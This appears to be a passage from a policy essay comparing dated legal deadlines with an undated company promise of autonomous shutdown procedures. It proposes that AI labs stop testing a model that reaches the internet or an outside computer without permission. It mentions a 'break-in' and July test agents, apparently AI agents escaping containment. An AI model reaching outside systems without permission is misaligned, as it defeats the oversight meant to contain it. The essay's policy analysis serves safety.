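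A legal deadline can stay in force after public attention fades. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The law phased out single-hull tankers by 2015, long after most people had stopped thinking about the spill. Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for the new verification organisations. A later governor could change that date, but would have to do so openly. OpenAI's promise of eventual "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" has no date, so the company can keep delaying them without breaking its promise.

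Both lessons could improve the Seoul clause on thresholds, in which signatories promised to give examples of when a model would pose intolerable risk. The break-in suggests an example that doesn't depend on how much damage occurs. A company could promise to stop testing a model if it reaches the internet or any outside computer without permission, and to resume only after an outside reviewer agrees. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The rule would also interrupt tests over some harmless lapses, so companies would want exceptions. They could publish each exception with an expiry date and renew it only after checking whether it would have let the July agents continue.
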